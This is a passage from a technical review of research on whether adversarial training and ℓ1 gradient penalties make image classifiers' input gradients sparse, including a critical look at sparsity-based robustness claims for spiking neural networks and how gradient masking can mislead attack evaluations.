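Chalasani and colleagues then tested whether the effect carries over to deep networks. They estimated how much each input value contributed to the output with Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one. They scored the result with the Gini index, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for sparser lists. For a logistic regression on spam emails, adversarial training raised the average score by 0.17, and ordinary training with an ℓ1 penalty on the weights raised it by 0.15. The gap was much larger for convolutional networks, where adversarial training raised the score by 0.06 on MNIST and 0.081 on CIFAR-10, while the ℓ1 penalty raised it by 0.004 and 0.022. This makes sense because adversarial training acts more directly on the input gradient, which in a deep network combines the weights of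 every layer and can be dense even when many individual weights are small.

### The penalty in a deep network

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derived the corresponding result for differentiable networks of any depth. Suppose that half of the training loss comes from clean images and half from the same images after an ℓ∞ attack of size ε. If the attack raises the loss by about ε‖g‖1, the training loss is

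½ L(x) + ½ L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + (ε/2) ‖g‖1

So for small ε, training on FGSM examples amounts to ordinary training with an ℓ1 penalty on the input gradient. With ℓ2 attacks, the penalty is on ‖g‖2 instead, a method called double backpropagation that dates from 1991.

This does not guarantee a sparse gradient. A network can lower ‖g‖1 by shrinking every entry by the same factor, which leaves the gradient as evenly spread as before. It can also have a small gradient at the training images and a large one nearby, as the version of SOAR trained on clean images probably did. We therefore need experiments as well as theory to tell whether adversarial training makes gradients sparser, and the answer can depend on how we measure sparsity.

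### Three measures of sparsity

The share of entries that are exactly zero treats an entry of 0.0000001 like an entry of 1. A thresholded share counts all entries below a chosen magnitude. Hoyer sparsity compares two norms of the same gradient. For a gradient with d entries it is

( √d − ‖g‖1/‖g‖2 ) / ( √d − 1 )

The sparsity score equals 0 when all entries of the gradient have the same magnitude and 1 when only one entry is non-zero. Multiplying the whole gradient by a constant does not change the score, because it multiplies both norms in the score equally.

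The table applies all three to gradients with four entries, using a threshold of 0.004.

| Gradient | Exact zeros | Share below 0.004 | ℓ1 norm | Hoyer sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.05, 0.03, 0.01, 0.01) | 0% | 0% | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| The same, ten times smaller | 0% | 75% | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| (0.10, 0, 0, 0) | 75% | 75% | 0.10 | 1 |

Dividing every entry by ten raises the thresholded share from 0% to 75%, the same as for a gradient that depends on a single input, even though the gradient is spread over the four inputs exactly as before. Adversarial training usually makes gradients much smaller, so we would expect it to raise the thresholded share even if it did nothing else.

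### The theorem for two-layer networks

Lunk and colleagues proved a result that explains why sparsity might appear in simple nonlinear networks. It concerns networks with one hidden layer that separate two classes, labelled 0 and 1. The hidden neurons are ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training minimises

average loss + ε · (total variation) + λ · (weight decay)

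The total variation measures how far an attacker could push the network's output in the wrong direction. For each training image of class 0, it takes the largest rise in the output within the budget, and for each image of class 1 the largest fall. It averages these and divides by ε. Weight decay is half the sum of the squared weights.

The theorem describes what happens as the numbers of training images and neurons grow without limit while ε and λ shrink to zero. The budget ε has to shrink slowly enough. With as many neurons as images, for example, it may shrink in proportion to 1/∛n, where n is the number of images. The ratio λ/ε has to approach some positive number α. The best networks then approach a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss, or at least some sequence of them does. Among all the classifiers with this lowest loss, it is one that minimises

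average ‖∇f‖1 + α · (complexity)

Here f is the classifier's output, and its complexity is the smallest weight-decay penalty of any network, of any width, that computes f. When several classifiers fit the data equally well, this kind of training selects one that is simple and has a small ℓ1 gradient norm.

Lunk and colleagues illustrate this with points in a square. In a smaller square at the centre, each point's label is set by a coin toss, so every boundary through that region is equally accurate. Ordinary training produced a tangled boundary. Training against an ℓ∞ attacker produced a short one with horizontal and vertical stretches, and training against an ℓ2 attacker produced one that was roughly diagonal. Along a horizontal boundary, only the vertical coordinate affects the answer, so only one of the gradient's two entries is non-zero.

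The geometry explains the difference between the two attackers, but it also shows that a small ℓ1 norm doesn't force sparsity. Suppose a boundary has to join opposite corners of a square with sides of length 1. The diagonal has length 1.41, and a path along two sides has length 2. Under an ℓ2 penalty, a boundary's penalty equals its length, so the diagonal's is smaller. Under an ℓ1 penalty, each unit of length on the diagonal is penalized 1.41 times as much as a unit along the sides, because the gradient on the diagonal has two equal entries. The diagonal's total penalty is then 1.41 × 1.41, or 2, the same as for the path along the sides. Something other than the ℓ1 penalty, perhaps the complexity term or the training procedure, has to determine which boundary results.

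The theorem also implies that sparsity may take two forms. Lunk and colleagues expect many images to have no gradient at all, and images near the boundary to have a gradient with few non-zero entries. So a zero gradient is not necessarily a sign of masking.

Several of the assumptions are far from ordinary practice:

- The networks have only one hidden layer. Lunk and colleagues expect the result to extend to deep residual networks, but for other deep networks the necessary theory doesn't yet exist.
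- Their training objective matches standard adversarial training only for particular losses, and cross-entropy is not one of them.
- The budget shrinks to zero, whereas networks in practice train with a fixed budget such as 8/255.
- Data must be possible everywhere in the input region. Photographs probably fill only a tiny part of the space of all possible images.
- The theorem is about networks that minimise the objective, or nearly do, and training may not find them.

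### How sparsity changes with the training budget

Their experiments go well beyond these assumptions. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several ℓ∞ budgets, using five random seeds for each, and examined ResNet-50 networks that Salman and colleagues had trained on ImageNet. On both datasets, networks trained with larger budgets had gradients with smaller ℓ1 norms, higher thresholded shares and higher Hoyer sparsity. Even a small budget, which hardly affected accuracy on clean images, produced a much lower norm and a sparser gradient than ordinary training. The results varied very little between seeds.

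The rise in Hoyer sparsity is the most useful of these findings, because uniform shrinking can't explain it. Lunk and colleagues also ran two controls on CIFAR-10. In ordinary training, changing the weight decay had very little effect on Hoyer sparsity. Adversarial training with an ℓ2 attacker changed the networks' robust accuracy and the ℓ1 norm of their gradients, but Hoyer sparsity fell slightly as the ℓ2 budget grew. This fits the theory well, since an ℓ2 attacker corresponds to a penalty without the constant pull towards zero.

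The ℓ2 control also suggests that a network can become more robust without a sparser gradient. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, attacked other networks of the same type, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with 40-step PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Accuracy fell to 0% for an ordinary network, 34.61% for one trained against ℓ2 attacks, and 44.81% for one trained against ℓ∞ attacks. If ℓ2 training also left the Hoyer sparsity of these networks unchanged, most of the gain in robustness did not require sparser gradients.

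The increase in sparsity can also be modest. In an experiment closer to the theorem, Lunk and colleagues trained networks with 4,096 hidden neurons to tell frogs from ships. Hoyer sparsity was about 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 with their own objective. For an image with 3,072 values, a gradient would score 0.12 if 78% of its entries were equal in size and the rest were zero, and 0.20 if that share were 65%. Random numbers from a normal distribution would score about 0.21. The adversarially trained network had a less even gradient than the ordinary one, but few people would call it sparse on its own.

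An ImageNet network trained with a budget of 1/255 also had very few gradient entries that were exactly zero, although most were extremely close to it. FGSM and PGD ignore the size of an entry, so they can still change almost the whole image. If the small entries are accurate rather than masked, these changes do little damage.

### Sparse saliency maps

Researchers had noticed the effect years earlier while trying to explain which parts of an image influence a network's output. A saliency map shows the gradient of an output, usually a class score, with respect to the input, and its bright pixels mark large entries. For ordinary networks, the map tends to look like noise.

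Zhang and Zhu described the maps of adversarially trained networks as much sparser than those of ordinary networks and concentrated on the outlines of objects. They judged this by eye, mostly from maps that averaged the gradient over 100 noisy copies of an image, but plain gradients led them to the same conclusion. They also showed that the difference affects what the networks rely on. They tested the networks on photographs of everyday objects redrawn in the style of random paintings, which destroys texture but keeps shapes. An ordinary network recognised 16.83% of the images it had classified correctly before the change, compared with 19.75% to 22.53% for adversarially trained networks.

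Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, studied a related property, the alignment between an image and its saliency map. For a linear classifier without a constant term, the Euclidean distance from an image x to the decision boundary is

|x · w| / ‖w‖2

This is also their measure of alignment, so a more robust linear classifier necessarily has a saliency map more like the image. In their ImageNet networks, median alignment rose with median robustness, but there was no visible correlation between the two across individual images. They trained these networks with a penalty on the squared ℓ2 norm of the gradient, so the theory for ℓ∞ attackers doesn't predict sparse maps. Lunk and colleagues cite this paper, along with work by Zhang and Zhu and by Chalasani and colleagues, as earlier evidence for sparse and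 interpretable maps, but this paper is evidence only that the maps are interpretable.

A saliency map can also look like the image when the network is not robust. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained a network so that its saliency map matched the edges in each image. The map uses absolute values, so the network could learn gradients of the right size in the right places while their signs flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel. This training gave no robustness. When they matched the signed gradient to the edges instead, a Swin Transformer, a modern image network, kept 35.02% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255.

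### Penalising the gradient directly

If ℓ∞ training works like an ℓ1 penalty on the input gradient, one should be able to apply the penalty on its own and never generate an attack. Earlier attempts had given disappointing results on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues made it work on ImageNet by training a Swin Transformer on unmodified images to minimise

0.8 · (cross-entropy loss) + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖g‖1

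where ε is 4/255 and σ is a constant that adjusts for the scaling of the pixel values. The table compares the result with ordinary training and with adversarial training of the same design.

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

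The penalty achieved about 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at 4/255, with about 60% of the computation. On CIFAR-10, a smaller network trained with the penalty had 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 42.05% for adversarial training.

A network trained to have a small cross-entropy gradient may be masking its gradients, since SOAR appeared robust under attacks on the cross-entropy loss but collapsed under the DLR loss. This network did not collapse under AutoAttack, which includes attacks with other losses and the query-based Square attack. Adding an attack on the DLR loss and another that searches for the decision boundary increased the success rate by only 0.08 percentage points, and doubling the number of steps in all attacks except Square increased it by 0.02 points. Adversarial examples transferred from the adversarially trained network left 63.59%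 accuracy, while direct PGD with 100 steps left 54%, so the white-box attack was stronger, as expected without masking. Accuracy also fell smoothly towards zero as the perturbation budget grew.

The remaining gap probably comes from how the two robust networks behave away from the clean image. At clean images, both had an average ℓ2 gradient norm of 0.31, compared with 28.7 for ordinary training. Along the path of a PGD attack, the gradient and the curvature grew faster in the penalised network than in the adversarially trained one. The penalty applies only at the clean image, whereas adversarial training also penalises high loss elsewhere in the ball.

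### Why smooth activation functions mattered

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced the earlier failures largely to the choice of activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output. They compared ReLU with two smooth alternatives, GeLU and SiLU, in otherwise identical ResNet-50 networks. The accuracies are again on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, attacked | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
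|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

To reduce the penalty, the optimiser has to compute how a small change in the weights would alter the input gradient. The slope of a ReLU is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so the input gradient jumps when a neuron switches on or off, and derivatives taken before the jump do not predict it. The defender then has much the same problem as an attacker facing a staircase function. The slopes of GeLU and SiLU change gradually, so their derivatives give the optimiser usable information. Adversarial training differentiates the loss at attacked images and never differentiates the input gradient, so it works almost as well with ReLU as with smooth activations. The choice of optimiser also mattered, and training could fail even in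 smooth networks if the early steps were too large.

The adversarially trained Swin Transformer had more gradient entries very close to zero than the one trained with a direct ℓ1 penalty, even though its average entry was slightly larger. Almost all of the difference came from the green colour channel, for reasons that remain unclear. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues doubled the penalty on that channel, robust accuracy fell from 51.66% to 51.38%. The ℓ1 norm therefore explains only part of the sparsity from adversarial training. The extra near-zero entries probably contribute little to robustness, since they were already too small to add much to the norm.

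### Evidence that the robustness is real

Adversarial training rewards correct answers under attack, and the gradient penalty rewards a small gradient norm. None of these training methods rewards a network for the number of zeros in its gradient, so sparsity is a by-product. Some of the spiking networks in the next section are instead trained with a penalty intended to make the gradient sparse. For the methods in this section, the case for robustness rests on attacks that would have had a good chance of succeeding if the gradients were masked.

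FGSM training shows why the strong attacks are necessary. To first order, it applies the same ℓ1 penalty as the methods above. But when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin Transformer this way, it eventually resisted only the one-step attack. After 57 passes through the data, its accuracy was 52% under FGSM but 9.78% under 100-step PGD. The network trained with the explicit penalty did not collapse in this way.

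Their measurements on ResNet-50 networks also show that a small gradient at a single image can be misleading. Ten-step PGD failed on only 0.25% of images for an ordinary network. The gradient's ℓ1 norm averaged 0.030 on those images and 3,021 on the images where the attack succeeded. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 0%, so the small gradients did not mean that it was stable at the images where PGD failed. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50 by Salman and colleagues, whose networks Lunk and colleagues used for their ImageNet measurements, the norm averaged 11.78 on images where PGD failed, almost 400 times the ordinary network's average. Yet Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues list its accuracy as 39.98% under PGD and 34.96% under AutoAttack, so AutoAttack also failed on most of the images where PGD failed.

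## The claim that sparse gradients make spiking networks robust

Some researchers who work on spiking neural networks treat sparse gradients as a source of robustness, not just a by-product of training for robustness. This claim is especially hard to test in these networks because any gradient a researcher measures is a substitute for the true one.

### A neuron with a threshold

A spiking neuron receives input over a series of time steps and adds it to a running total called the membrane potential, u. When the potential reaches a threshold θ, the neuron emits a spike and the potential returns to zero. In symbols, with s for the neuron's output:

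u[t] = τ · u[t−1] · (1 − s[t−1]) + input[t]

s[t] = 1 if u[t] ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise

The constant τ sets how much of the potential carries over from one step to the next. Liu and colleagues use neurons that keep all of it (τ = 1), show the network the same image at each of eight steps, and use each output neuron's spike count as the score for its class.

Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 1, resets to zero after each spike, and receives 0.49 at every step. Its potential goes 0.49, 0.98, 1.47, so it spikes at the third step and again at the sixth, giving two spikes in eight steps. Any input from 0.25 up to just below 0.5 gives the same count. At 0.5, the neuron spikes at every second step, or four times in eight steps. The spike count is a step function of the input, so its slope at 0.49 is zero even though raising the input by 0.01 would double the count.

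A network built from such neurons is also a step function. *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, which set out the standard remedy, describes the resulting loss as having plateaus where the gradient is zero. Without a gradient to follow, gradient descent cannot train the network, and FGSM and PGD cannot attack it.

### The substitute derivative

Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke explain in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2019) that the remedy is a surrogate gradient. If v = u − θ is the distance from the threshold, the arctangent surrogate with α = 2 is 1/(1 + π²v²). Liu and colleagues instead train with a triangular surrogate, which falls linearly from 1 at the threshold to 0 at a distance of 1. The table compares the two.

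| Distance from threshold | Arctangent, α = 2 | Triangle, width 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.996 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0 |

The neuron that receives 0.49 misses the threshold by only 0.02 at the second step, so an attacker can see from either curve that a small push there could matter. For neurons far from the threshold, the triangle gives exactly zero, while the arctangent never does. The same trained network can therefore have many zeros in its gradient with the triangle and none with the arctangent.

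A small surrogate derivative can also reflect either real stability or a hidden weakness. A neuron far from its threshold is harder to flip, which makes the network more stable. But it receives input from many others, and many small changes can add up to flip it, in which case a gradient of zero would not help an attacker find those changes.

The surrogate gradient can also point in the wrong direction. In *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks*, Gygax and Zenke (2024) built a tiny network from steep but smooth curves, so that they could compare its true gradient with a surrogate gradient computed from flatter curves. For one choice of weights, the two derivatives with respect to the first weight had opposite signs. That weight and the input enter the network only as a product, so the same error can affect the input gradient. For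 example, with the first weight at 0.01 and the others unchanged, an attack using the surrogate gradient would move the input in the wrong direction.

They also asked whether a surrogate gradient might be the exact gradient of some other, smoother function. If it were, its integral around any closed loop would be zero. In their network the integral was not zero, so no such function exists.

### A theorem about a ratio

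Liu and colleagues observed that a spiking network coped well with random changes to an image, even fairly large ones, but failed under small FGSM changes. They reasoned that narrowing this gap would make the network more robust, and they looked for a quantity that controls the gap.

Let f be the probability that the network gives to the correct class, and g the gradient of f with respect to the image. They define random vulnerability as the average squared change in f when every pixel value moves by a random amount between −ε and ε. Adversarial vulnerability is the largest squared change that any permitted perturbation can cause. For small ε, the derivation goes as follows:

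1. Treat f as linear, so that a change εδ, with each δᵢ between −1 and 1, alters f by about ε(g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …).
2. For random changes, square this sum and take the average. The products of different δᵢ average to zero because they are independent, and each δᵢ² averages 1/3. Random vulnerability is therefore ε²‖g‖2²/3.
3. For the worst change, set each δᵢ to the sign of gᵢ. Adversarial vulnerability is ε²‖g‖1².
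4. Divide the second result by the first. The ratio is 3‖g‖1²/‖g‖2².

The ℓ1 norm of a vector is never smaller than its ℓ2 norm, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is never larger than √‖g‖0 times the ℓ2 norm. So

3 ≤ adversarial vulnerability / random vulnerability ≤ 3‖g‖0

A sparser gradient has a smaller ‖g‖0, which lowers the ceiling on the ratio.

The algebra is correct for a differentiable function, but a ratio can fall because its denominator rises. The earlier CIFAR-10 example shows this if we treat its dense and sparse gradients as gradients of f. The dense gradient had 3,072 entries of 0.001, and the sparse one had 30 entries of 0.1.

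| | Dense gradient | Sparse gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial vulnerability, divided by ε² | 9.4 | 9.0 |
| Random vulnerability, divided by ε² | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Ratio | 9,216 | 90 |
| Upper bound, 3‖g‖0 | 9,216 | 90 |

The sparse network's ratio is about a hundred times smaller, but an attacker can do almost as much damage to it. The ratio is smaller almost entirely because the sparse network is a hundred times more vulnerable to random noise.

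The gradient's size doesn't affect the ratio either. Multiplying every entry of g by 100 makes both kinds of vulnerability 10,000 times larger but leaves the ratio and its bound unchanged. The ratio depends only on ‖g‖1/‖g‖2, the same quantity that determines Hoyer sparsity, so it measures how evenly the gradient is spread. The theorem supports a claim about robustness only with the added assumption that random vulnerability stays fixed or falls.

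Liu and colleagues checked this for their own networks by adding random noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel value, about three times the usual budget. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary spiking network kept 67.5% accuracy, while networks trained with their method kept 86.3%, or 81.9% with adversarial training as well. Random vulnerability fell, so their method did not simply trade one weakness for another. But under their own formula, that fall means the gradients' ℓ2 norm shrank, and the theorem does not address shrinking gradients.

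The linear approximation in the derivation has a more basic problem. Liu and colleagues assume a spiking network that surrogate gradients have made differentiable, but the network that classifies the images is still discontinuous. At almost any image, a small enough change flips no neuron and leaves f unchanged, so both kinds of vulnerability are zero and their ratio is undefined. Liu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that random vulnerability is not zero. At a realistic perturbation budget, some neurons do flip, and the damage depends on which ones and how far away their thresholds are. The surrogate gradient may predict this damage well, but the theorem doesn't show that it does. Applying the theorem to a smooth function whose gradient is g doesn't work either, because Gygax and Zenke found that in general no such function exists.

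### A penalty on the ℓ1 norm

The natural way to use the theorem is to add ‖g‖0, the number of non-zero entries in g, to the training loss. Minimising that count is computationally intractable, so Liu and colleagues used a common substitute, the ℓ1 norm. Spiking networks failed to train when they differentiated this norm directly. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues had similar trouble with ReLU networks, whose slopes also change abruptly.

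Their solution was to estimate the norm from two runs of the network:

training loss = cross-entropy + λ · | f(x + h·sign(g)) − f(x) | / h

Here h is 0.01 and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For this purpose, f compares the correct class only with its strongest rival. If the correct class has n spikes and the rival has m, then f = eⁿ/(eⁿ + eᵐ).

Shrinking every entry equally also reduces the penalty, without creating any zeros. Liu and colleagues plot the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the gradient for different values of λ, and both fall steeply as λ grows, but they don't report ‖g‖0. They do show that the gradient's entries cluster more closely around zero and that its heatmaps look sparser. Uniform shrinking would also produce the tighter clustering, if they plotted the entries at their original scale. *MPD-SGR* (2025), a later defence, targets the size of the surrogate gradient, and in that respect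 it follows the first-order rule more closely.

One point in the penalty's favour is that both values of f come from the real network, including its steps, and only the direction between them comes from the surrogate. A low penalty therefore means that the network's actual output changed little along that direction. The penalty is also close to adversarial training. Liu and colleagues stress that x + h·sign(g) is not an adversarial example, partly because h should be small, but h is larger than the budget of 2/255 (about 0.008) they used for adversarial training, if both use the same pixel scale.

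As printed, however, the step in the formula raises the probability of the correct class, while an attacker tries to lower it. The two changes would be equal in size if f were linear, but with a lead of three spikes, f is 0.95, and one more spike raises it by 0.03 while one fewer lowers it by 0.07. At the largest possible lead, eight spikes to none, f cannot rise at all, so the penalty could be zero for a very confident network however much an attacker might lower f. SOAR's penalty similarly lost its effect on images where the network was almost certain.

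Liu and colleagues also hope that sparse gradients will trap images in local minima of f, where gradient-based attacks can't reach them. At a true local minimum, small changes cannot lower f, so the network would be stable for some distance around the image. That distance is unclear and may be smaller than the attack's budget. A zero gradient also occurs at a local maximum, where f falls in every direction, and on a plateau. Training pushes f up at the training images, so a maximum or a plateau seems more likely than a minimum. A gradient-based attack could fail in all of these cases, but the network would be robust in only some of them.

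### What the penalty achieved

The main test compared four versions of WRN-16, a 16-layer residual network with spiking neurons, on CIFAR-10. All attacks had a budget of 8/255. Auto-PGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack, adjusts its own step size.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 30 steps | PGD, 50 steps | Auto-PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.89% | 5.23% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
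| Adversarial | 90.97% | 33.49% | 14.89% | 14.62% | 9.13% |
| Penalty | 86.57% | 34.79% | 12.27% | 11.70% | 8.25% |
| Both | 85.63% | 48.47% | 37.04% | 36.74% | 29.03% |

The penalty alone was slightly less effective than adversarial training alone and lowered clean accuracy more. Combining them worked far better than either, and accuracy under 30-step PGD exceeded the sum of the two separate figures. However, the adversarial training was a weak baseline because it used only a quarter of the test perturbation budget, and a conventional network trained at the full budget keeps around 46% accuracy. Part of the combination's gain may come from compensating for this weak training.

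Liu and colleagues tested for masking in three ways, the most important of which was an ensemble of attacks. Özdenizci and Legenstein, in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023), had pointed out that earlier studies attacked spiking networks only with the surrogate used in training. An attacker can choose a different surrogate, and *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that relying on the training surrogate can give a false sense of security. Liu and colleagues attacked each image with triangle, sigmoid and arctangent surrogates, and with a method that estimates gradients from neurons' average firing rates. They counted the image as a failure if any of these attacks fooled the network.

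They also ran black-box attacks. Under 50-step PGD, the WRN-16 with both kinds of training had 49.97% accuracy against the black-box attack and 36.74% against the white-box attack. The white-box attack was stronger, which rules out only the clearest kind of masking.

The third check, in an appendix, varied the width of the triangle. They attacked another architecture, VGG-11, with ten-step PGD at 30 widths from 0.1 to 3.0, and again counted a success at any width.

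| Surrogates used in the attack | Adversarial training | Adversarial training and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Training surrogate only | 21.32% | 33.67% |
| Ensemble | 18.18% | 30.54% |
| Triangles of 30 widths | 16.16% | 27.06% |

The search over widths lowered the combined method's accuracy by 6.6 points, so attacks with the training surrogate had missed some adversarial examples. Liu and colleagues conclude that changing the width gives an attacker no significant advantage over changing the shape. That seems to understate the effect of width, since the search over widths lowered accuracy 3.5 points further than the ensemble did. Their broader point holds up better, because the combined method led adversarial training by 12.4 points under the first two attacks and still led by 10.9 under the third.

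The choice of optimiser made at least as much difference. On the WRN-16, ten steps of Auto-PGD left 29.03% accuracy, while 50 steps of ordinary PGD left 36.74%. Ordinary PGD had reached a plateau rather than converged, since going from 30 to 50 steps lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. The tests did not combine Auto-PGD with the search over widths, so this network's true accuracy under attack is probably below 29.03%.

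Results from another group suggest that the penalty helps little on a harder dataset without adversarial training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared the penalty with their own defence on CIFAR-100, using a WRN-16 with four time steps. Under 40-step PGD, accuracy was 0.3% with the penalty alone, 6.72% with adversarial training alone, and 9.78% with both. Under 40-step Auto-PGD, it was 7.20% with both and 3.62% with adversarial training alone. Adding the penalty to adversarial training therefore gained only 3 to 4 percentage points. Liu and colleagues had reported a higher accuracy for the combination, 18.11% under 50-step PGD, but with eight time steps and different training settings.

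Stronger attacks have lowered the figures further without removing the advantage. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a better surrogate gradient and optimiser raised the attack's success rate against CIFAR-10 networks with the combined training from 60.82% to 77.00%. That was still the lowest rate among the four training methods compared.

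The penalty probably makes spiking networks somewhat more robust when combined with adversarial training. The evidence that sparsity is the reason is much weaker, because the training objective was an ℓ1 norm and both the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms fell. The first-order rule predicts better robustness from the smaller ℓ1 norm alone.

### Robustness without a defence

Luu, Luu and colleagues (2025) went further in *Accuracy-robustness trade-off via spiking neural network gradient sparsity trail* (also titled *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness*), reporting robust spiking networks without any defence. They trained SEW-ResNets, a family of spiking residual networks, in the ordinary way with the arctangent surrogate, and attacked them with FGSM and seven-step PGD at 8/255. For comparison, they list a WRN-16 trained by regularised adversarial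 training, which also limits how much each layer can amplify a change. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-16, regularised adversarial training | 92.69% | 50.78% | 22.71% |
| SEW-ResNet18, no defence | 73.78% | 46.99% | 34.33% |
| SEW-ResNet34, no defence | 74.16% | 49.20% | 36.98% |
| SEW-ResNet50, no defence | 73.34% | 51.09% | 40.55% |

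An undefended network that keeps 40% accuracy under PGD would be remarkable. In tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, the undefended WRN-16 fell to 0% under the same number of steps. The SEW-ResNets also had unusually low clean accuracy, almost 20 points below the defended network on CIFAR-10 and about 30 points below it on CIFAR-100 (38.91% for SEW-ResNet50 against 69.32%). A network that has learned less may respond less sharply to its input, so some of the robustness could be genuine but come with a large loss of clean accuracy.

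Seven steps of PGD are too few to settle the question. One of the networks that Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained without adversarial examples kept 11.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after seven steps but only 0.45% after 40. Luu and colleagues' networks also lost accuracy in an unusual pattern as the perturbation budget grew. Between 2/255 and 8/255, the defended WRN-16 lost about 70% of its accuracy under PGD and SEW-ResNet18 only about 35%, although SEW-ResNet18 was more vulnerable to small changes. One would expect an early fall followed by a flatter curve if the gradient is useful close to the image and unreliable further away.

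Luu and colleagues say the results led them to suspect obfuscated gradients. They acknowledge that they did not test BPDA or EOT, and they suggest future work on better attacks for networks whose very sparse gradients make white-box attacks ineffective. If sparse gradients defeat the attack but a better attack might succeed, the networks' gradients are masked.

Their evidence against masking is the norm check, which is weak evidence here because the gradients come from the arctangent curve. In the same measurements inside SEW-ResNet18, sparsity was highest in the residual blocks, ranging from 29.01% at the spiking neurons to 37.88% at the max-pooling operation. They conclude that this natural sparsity weakens attacks and cite the theorem of Liu and colleagues in support.

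The theorem concerns the gradient at the image, which can be dense even when gradients deeper in the network are sparse. Each entry of the gradient at a convolution's input is a sum of contributions from many of its outputs. For a layer with 64 3×3 filters, the sum can have up to 576 terms, and it is zero only if they are all zero or cancel. Even if 37.88% of the entries at the image were zero, the upper bound on the ratio would fall only from 9,216 to about 5,700. For a gradient of fixed Euclidean length, the largest possible ℓ1 norm would fall by about 21%, which seems far too little to turn a defenceless network into one that keeps a third of its accuracy or more.

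Luu and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation for the low clean accuracy. By the chain rule, the gradient that trains the first layer's weights and the gradient that an attacker uses share most of their factors. Zeros in the shared factors affect both gradients, so they argue that sparsity both slows learning and weakens attacks. They try to make this precise by dividing one upper bound by another, which does not in general give an upper bound on the ratio. The qualitative argument is plausible, but it supports masking at least as well as robustness, because gradients that carry too little information to train the network properly probably also carry too little for an attacker to find its weaknesses.

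### Max pooling and average pooling

To test whether sparsity was responsible, Luu and colleagues replaced max pooling with average pooling. Both divide the input into small windows and summarise each with one number. Max pooling takes the largest value and sends the gradient back only to the position that supplied it, so every other position in the window gets zero. Average pooling takes the mean and shares the gradient equally. With average pooling, sparsity at the pooling operation fell from 37.88% to zero, and at some spiking neurons it was as low as 16.52%.

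Luu and colleagues attribute the remaining zeros to the step function in the neurons. But their backward pass uses the arctangent curve, which is never zero, so the zeros must have another source.

Accuracy under PGD fell, as they had predicted. For SEW-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, it went from 34.33% to 25.72%, while clean accuracy rose from 73.78% to 75.76%. Across all nine combinations of three network sizes and three datasets, accuracy under PGD fell by 2.7 to 8.6 points and clean accuracy rose. Accuracy under FGSM changed little. It fell by at most 2.9 points, and two of the nine networks did slightly better with average pooling.

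The pattern is consistent enough to suggest that the pooling layer matters. It does not tell us why, because the swap changes both the network and the attack. Suppose the layer receives spikes, and consider a window of four neurons:

| Spikes in the window | Change | Max pooling | Average pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | One spike disappears | Stays at 1 | Falls from 0.5 to 0.25 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | One spike appears | Rises from 0 to 1 | Rises from 0 to 0.25 |

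In the first row, max pooling makes the network more stable because the remaining spike keeps the output at 1. In the second, it makes the network less stable. Whichever effect is larger, both change how the network responds to an altered image, so they would affect any kind of attack.

The gradient changes as well. When several positions tie for the maximum, standard software sends the whole gradient to one of them. In the empty window, a new spike in any of the four positions would switch the output on, but the attacker learns about only one. In the window with two spikes, the gradient implies that removing one would lower the output, but the attacker would need to remove both. With average pooling, the gradient correctly describes the effect of all four positions. PGD would therefore become more effective even if the two networks had the same adversarial examples.

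Luu and colleagues interpret the fall in accuracy as a loss of robustness, but a more effective attack could equally explain it. Distinguishing these explanations would require keeping the network fixed and changing only the gradient the attacker uses.

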